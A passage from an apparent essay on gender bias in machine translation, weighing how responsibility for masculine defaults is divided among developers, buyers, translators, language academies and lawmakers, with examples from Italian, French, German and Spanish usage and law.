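Established usage can change, however. Fumagalli and Rosola, in *The Case for a Duty to Use Gender-Fair Language in Democratic Representation*, compare two Italian politicians. In 2013 Laura Boldrini, who presided over the lower house of parliament, had to ask people to call her by the feminine *la Presidente*. In 2022 Giorgia Meloni, the first woman to become prime minister, had to issue a note asking for the masculine *il Signor Presidente del Consiglio*. People don't usually need to request the default, so Fumagalli and Rosola infer that the default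 for women in high office had changed within a decade.

They also argue that people who depart from the default signal allegiance to a group. Boldrini's request associated her with feminists, and Meloni's associated her with conservatives who reject gender-fair language. If they are right, a company can't stay out of the dispute by always using the masculine, because where the feminine has become normal, using the masculine also signals allegiance to a group.

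A company could still try to follow usage instead of leading it, by checking what careful writers now do and updating its system. That is a sensible limit on what developers owe, and a reason not to impose new endings on everybody, but developers could still let each user choose them.

### The system has to choose anyway

The main reply to all three arguments is that leaving the output alone is also a decision:

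1. When the source leaves a person's gender open, the output must still contain some form, whether masculine, feminine, double or neutral.
2. Each form has different effects on readers and on the people described.
3. Whoever designs the procedure for selecting the form should be able to justify it.

Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* describes how engineers in 2018 trained the system to produce three kinds of translation. They sorted training sentences into those with feminine words, those with masculine words and those with neither. They then added a label to the start of a sentence to request a feminine or masculine translation. They also trained the system to give what they called the default translation when a request named no gender.

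The translators of *Rebecca* had to give the cook a gender, and nobody would accuse them of bias for that. Likewise, nobody is at fault when a system has to choose a gender in a single sentence. This defense is weaker for a rule that resolves millions of sentences the same way, especially when the company could show two versions or use neutral wording. But this shows only that developers owe people a justification for the default, and they may have a good one for *les voisins*.

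### The system adds a skew of its own

A more direct argument, based on ordinary liability, is that people who make an inequality worse should at least undo the part they added. In several experiments, training or search made the output more masculine than the text the system had learned from. A developer whose system does this should correct the added bias, even if society is responsible for the rest.

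This argument does not depend on a theory of structural injustice or an opinion on the masculine generic, but it applies only to systems that amplify the masculine skew. Conti and colleagues found one speech translation system whose training had weakened it. A developer therefore has to measure each system before anyone can say how much of the skew comes from the system itself.

Developers can reply that the methods that cause the bias also improve translation for everybody. Beam search, for example, gives much better quality scores than sampling. That is a reason to keep the method, but developers should still look for a correction elsewhere so that a general improvement doesn't disadvantage women. Some corrections also lower quality scores only slightly. Splitting words into single characters made speech translation much more accurate for women and lowered the quality score by about one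 point.

### Scale and effort

Bias in a popular translation service affects all its users, but the developer can correct it for all of them with a single change. Young holds that people with more power over an unjust process have more responsibility for changing it, which would place the largest share on developers.

The effort required is another reason to hold translation companies responsible. Fumagalli and Rosola compare an English sentence about a schoolteacher whose pupils aren't interested in "what he says" with its Italian equivalent. To include women, an English speaker only has to replace "he", while an Italian speaker has to change or double the articles, nouns and adjectives for both the teacher and the pupils, or rewrite the whole sentence. Fumagalli and Rosola accept that this difficulty limits what one can ask of people in some contexts. A translation company can't use the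 same excuse, because it does most of the work once and a computer then applies it to every sentence.

A bad correction also does more harm when a system has many users. A system that neutralised every sentence would hide from all of them that a particular commissioner was a woman. The more people rely on a service, the more reason they have to worry about its influence on their language. These concerns suggest that the developer should make the system preserve any gender stated in the source, for every user. If the source gives no gender, the developer should avoid imposing one contested answer and offer a choice if there is room.

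### Output that returns as training text

The last argument for a duty to correct the bias is that masculine translations may lead to more masculine forms in later texts. People publish machine translations, later systems learn from what people publish, and readers may copy the forms they see. If so, a developer who doesn't correct the bias also shapes future texts.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The closest experiment, by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, didn't test what happens when a system learns to write from masculine output. The 2021 review by Savoldi and colleagues suggests that users may take the forms they see most often to be the most appropriate or prestigious, but this is a hypothesis about readers, unsupported by measurements of how they later write.

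The decline in masculine pronouns in American books began decades before online translation became common, so it shows that usage can change but not whether translation systems speed up or slow down the change. For now, the possibility of feedback gives developers good reason to monitor their training data, but it is a weak basis for accusing them of damaging the language.

### A duty not to use "he" or "she"

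In *He/She/They/Ze*, the philosophers Dembroff and Wodak (2018) defend two claims about the duties of individual English speakers. The moderate claim is that speakers have a duty not to use "he" or "she" for anyone who identifies as neither exclusively a man nor exclusively a woman. The radical claim is that speakers have a duty not to use gender-specific pronouns for anyone.

They give three arguments for the radical claim. First, if English keeps "he" and "she" and adds one more pronoun for everyone else, it treats people unequally, because only men and women get a pronoun of their own. A separate pronoun for every gender identity would be fairer but too hard to learn and too easy to get wrong. Second, gendered pronouns force people to reveal private information. Third, they encourage the belief that gender is relevant to everything a person does.

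Dembroff and Wodak's argument about privacy applies directly to translation. They imagine a gay man, John, who mentions a holiday with his partner. A colleague asks whether "she" is looking forward to it, and John must either come out by correcting the colleague or let the mistake stand. If John writes "my partner" in an English letter, a French translation with *ma compagne* wrongly identifies his partner as a woman, while one with *mon compagnon* reveals that his partner is a man, which he had kept private.

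Translators differ from other speakers because they report someone else's words. Translating the Finnish pronoun *hän* as "they" neither adds nor removes gender, but translating the Spanish *ella* ("she") as "they" removes the gender the author specified. It may also insult the person described. Dembroff and Wodak discuss the writer Julia Serano's objection that people use neutral pronouns for transgender women but not for other women, which implies that transgender women aren't really women. They accept that, while most people still use "he" and "she", the duty to avoid gendered pronouns has exceptions.

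They add that this implication disappears when an institution, such as an academic journal, uses "they" for everybody. A translation service could similarly write "they" whenever the source leaves the gender open. This rule is compatible with the moderate claim, the radical claim and the ordinary demand for fidelity, so someone who rejects the radical claim could still accept the rule. In *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually*, Saguy, Williams and colleagues, including Dembroff and Wodak, go further and defend neutral pronouns for everyone as a long-term aim.

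The argument is harder to apply to French or Portuguese. In 2018 Dembroff and Wodak left open whether it applies to those languages, noting that giving up "he" and "she" is much less drastic than removing grammatical gender from Portuguese. They later wrote in *How Much Gender is Too Much Gender?* that such arguments should extend to other languages unless there is a reason against it, such as a reason to preserve a highly gendered indigenous language. A developer therefore has a stronger duty to avoid gender that the source text doesn't support when translating into English, where "they" is available, than when translating into Portuguese, where the whole sentence may have to change.

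### Dividing the work

Young proposed four considerations for deciding how much each person should do: their power over the process, the privileges they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others. Beck agrees with critics who find these too vague, and points out that they can conflict, because powerful people often have little interest in change. They conflict in machine translation, where developers have the most power over the output but the people whose gender it gets wrong have the most interest in changing it.

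The table assigns tasks according to what each group can change and what it has the authority to decide.

| Group | What it controls | What others can reasonably ask of it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Data, design, defaults and tests | Preserve stated gender, remove added skew, explain the default |
| Buyers | Contracts and choice of service | Ask for error rates for women and men before buying |
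| Professional translators | The text they deliver | Correct gender errors and ask the client when in doubt |
| Users | What they publish or send | Check references to people they know |
| Language academies | Advice on the standard language | Say clearly which feminine and neutral forms are acceptable |
| Lawmakers | Duties of companies and public bodies | Set rules where errors can do serious harm |
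| Speakers at large | Usage, over time | Respect how particular people want others to refer to them |

Buyers can give developers a reason to change that they may otherwise lack. Young describes campaigns that asked city governments to take responsibility for the conditions in which the clothing they bought in bulk was made, and asked universities to do the same for clothing marketed under their names. In April 2003 the Milwaukee city council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour conditions. A hospital or university could similarly make a translation contract depend on how often the service gets gender right for women and for men. One customer has little influence on a large company, but many public bodies setting the same condition would have more.

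Research funders have comparable power and can use it before a system is built, which is closer to what Schiebinger wanted than repairing the system later. She reports that in December 2013 the European Commission began asking applicants to its Horizon 2020 programme to include gender analysis in their projects.

Professional translators can correct individual texts, but they didn't create most of the errors. A translator who charges a fixed price per word already does the extra work of correcting feminine versions without pay. If translators are expected to correct the bias, the client or the company that sells the raw translation should pay them for the additional time.

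Users are even less suited to be the main safeguard. In 2020 a journalist tested 440 translations for AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* and found 182 of them wrong, mostly because a feminine form had become masculine. Google had marked 68 of the wrong ones as "verified", a label for translations that several volunteers had agreed were correct. Volunteers may share the assumptions that caused the error, and a user who can't read the target language won't notice it.

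The people whom a system misgenders still have knowledge that developers need. Young argues that victims of an injustice share responsibility for ending it, since they know most about it and have the strongest interest in change, though they may need support from others. They have had little say in translation research. Only 12 of the 133 papers in the 2025 review surveyed people about their experiences or preferences, and one more described a project led by the community itself. Asking people how they want a system to refer to them is a better use of their knowledge than leaving them to correct the output without pay. Asking also carries a risk, because a service that stores users' gender holds sensitive information.

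Such preferences won't always favour reform. A translator who respects Meloni's request will use the masculine for a woman. So will one who respects the choice of the trade union leader Susanna Camusso, who used the masculine *segretario* in 2010 although she personally preferred the feminine. The purpose of asking is to let people choose how they are referred to, not to increase the number of feminine nouns.

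Speakers collectively have the most influence on a language, but each speaker has very little. Fumagalli and Rosola therefore place a heavier duty on politicians than on ordinary citizens, because politicians' public speech is less spontaneous and carries more authority and credibility. They call it an imperfect duty, which means that a politician has some freedom over when and how to fulfil it. A translation company holds no public office, but like a politician, it can plan its wording well in advance, which someone chatting with friends in Italian usually can't do.

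### What academies can decide

Language academies have authority over the standard language, so the Real Academia Española can say whether *niñe* belongs to standard Spanish. That authority doesn't extend to whether readers think equally of women and men when they see *los ciudadanos*, which researchers have to test with experiments.

Language academies also do not uniformly support masculine forms. The Académie française accepted feminine job titles in a February 2019 report but continued to oppose spellings that combine masculine and feminine endings. In 2023, the Accademia della Crusca, the Italian language academy, advised Italy's highest court of appeal against using the schwa (*-ə*) or asterisks in legal documents, but recommended feminine professional titles for women. Also in 2023, the Council for German Orthography decided that the gender star and similar signs are not part of the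 core of German spelling.

A developer who defers to these bodies has good grounds for not writing *professorə* by default, but must also use a feminine title for a lawyer whom the source identifies as a woman. Following these bodies' guidance therefore does not excuse the errors that researchers consider most serious.

Speakers sometimes deliberately break the rules set by language academies. Dembroff and Wodak cite a report that Israeli feminists and LGBT communities do this with the rules of the Academy of the Hebrew Language, for example by using a masculine verb and a feminine verb for themselves in the same sentence. If such a practice spread, a translation system that followed only the academy's rules would misrepresent how people write.

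### Laws on official language

Governments have given public bodies conflicting instructions. Spain's 2007 equality law directs public authorities to adopt non-sexist language in administration. Since April 2024, Bavaria has prohibited its authorities from using gender stars, colons and similar signs inside words in official writing, although officials can still name both sexes or use neutral wording. In February 2024, Argentina's government announced a ban on inclusive language in the national administration, covering *-e*, *x* and *@* as well as "unnecessary" feminine forms. Brazil's plain-language law of November 2025 bars public bodies from using new gender endings that conflict with established grammar.

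These measures govern what public bodies write. They could affect a machine translation once an office publishes it, but the office is responsible for complying, not the system's developer. The measures also make a single default for all customers impractical. An authority in Munich and a theatre in Berlin may need the same English text translated into German differently, so a setting that customers control would serve both better than a rule the developer sets.

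The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment. General translation isn't on the list, and the Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that need not count as high-risk. A US health-care regulation of 2024 came closer to regulating output by requiring health providers to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. The reviewer should correct a wrong gender along with other mistakes, but the requirement concerns accuracy in general, not masculine defaults.

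UN Women wants governments to do more. In 2026, before a United Nations meeting on AI governance in July, its *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* called for gender equality at every stage of an AI system's development, use and regulation. It reported that only 24 of 138 countries mentioned gender in a national AI strategy, and that 18 had substantive provisions on it. It covers AI in general and doesn't discuss translation. UN Women (2025) had already said that states should govern and regulate AI and that companies should remove gender bias from it.

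That division matches what states and companies can do, but a company can't remove a bias until someone defines it. When a teacher's gender is unknown, the French grammatical norm and the demand for equal treatment lead to different translations, and a law that only banned "gender bias" would leave courts to choose between them. Lawmakers could avoid this by starting with cases where the source text specifies a person's gender. Requiring official or medical translations to preserve that gender would protect women, men and non-binary people from clear errors without making a parliament decide what the masculine generic means.
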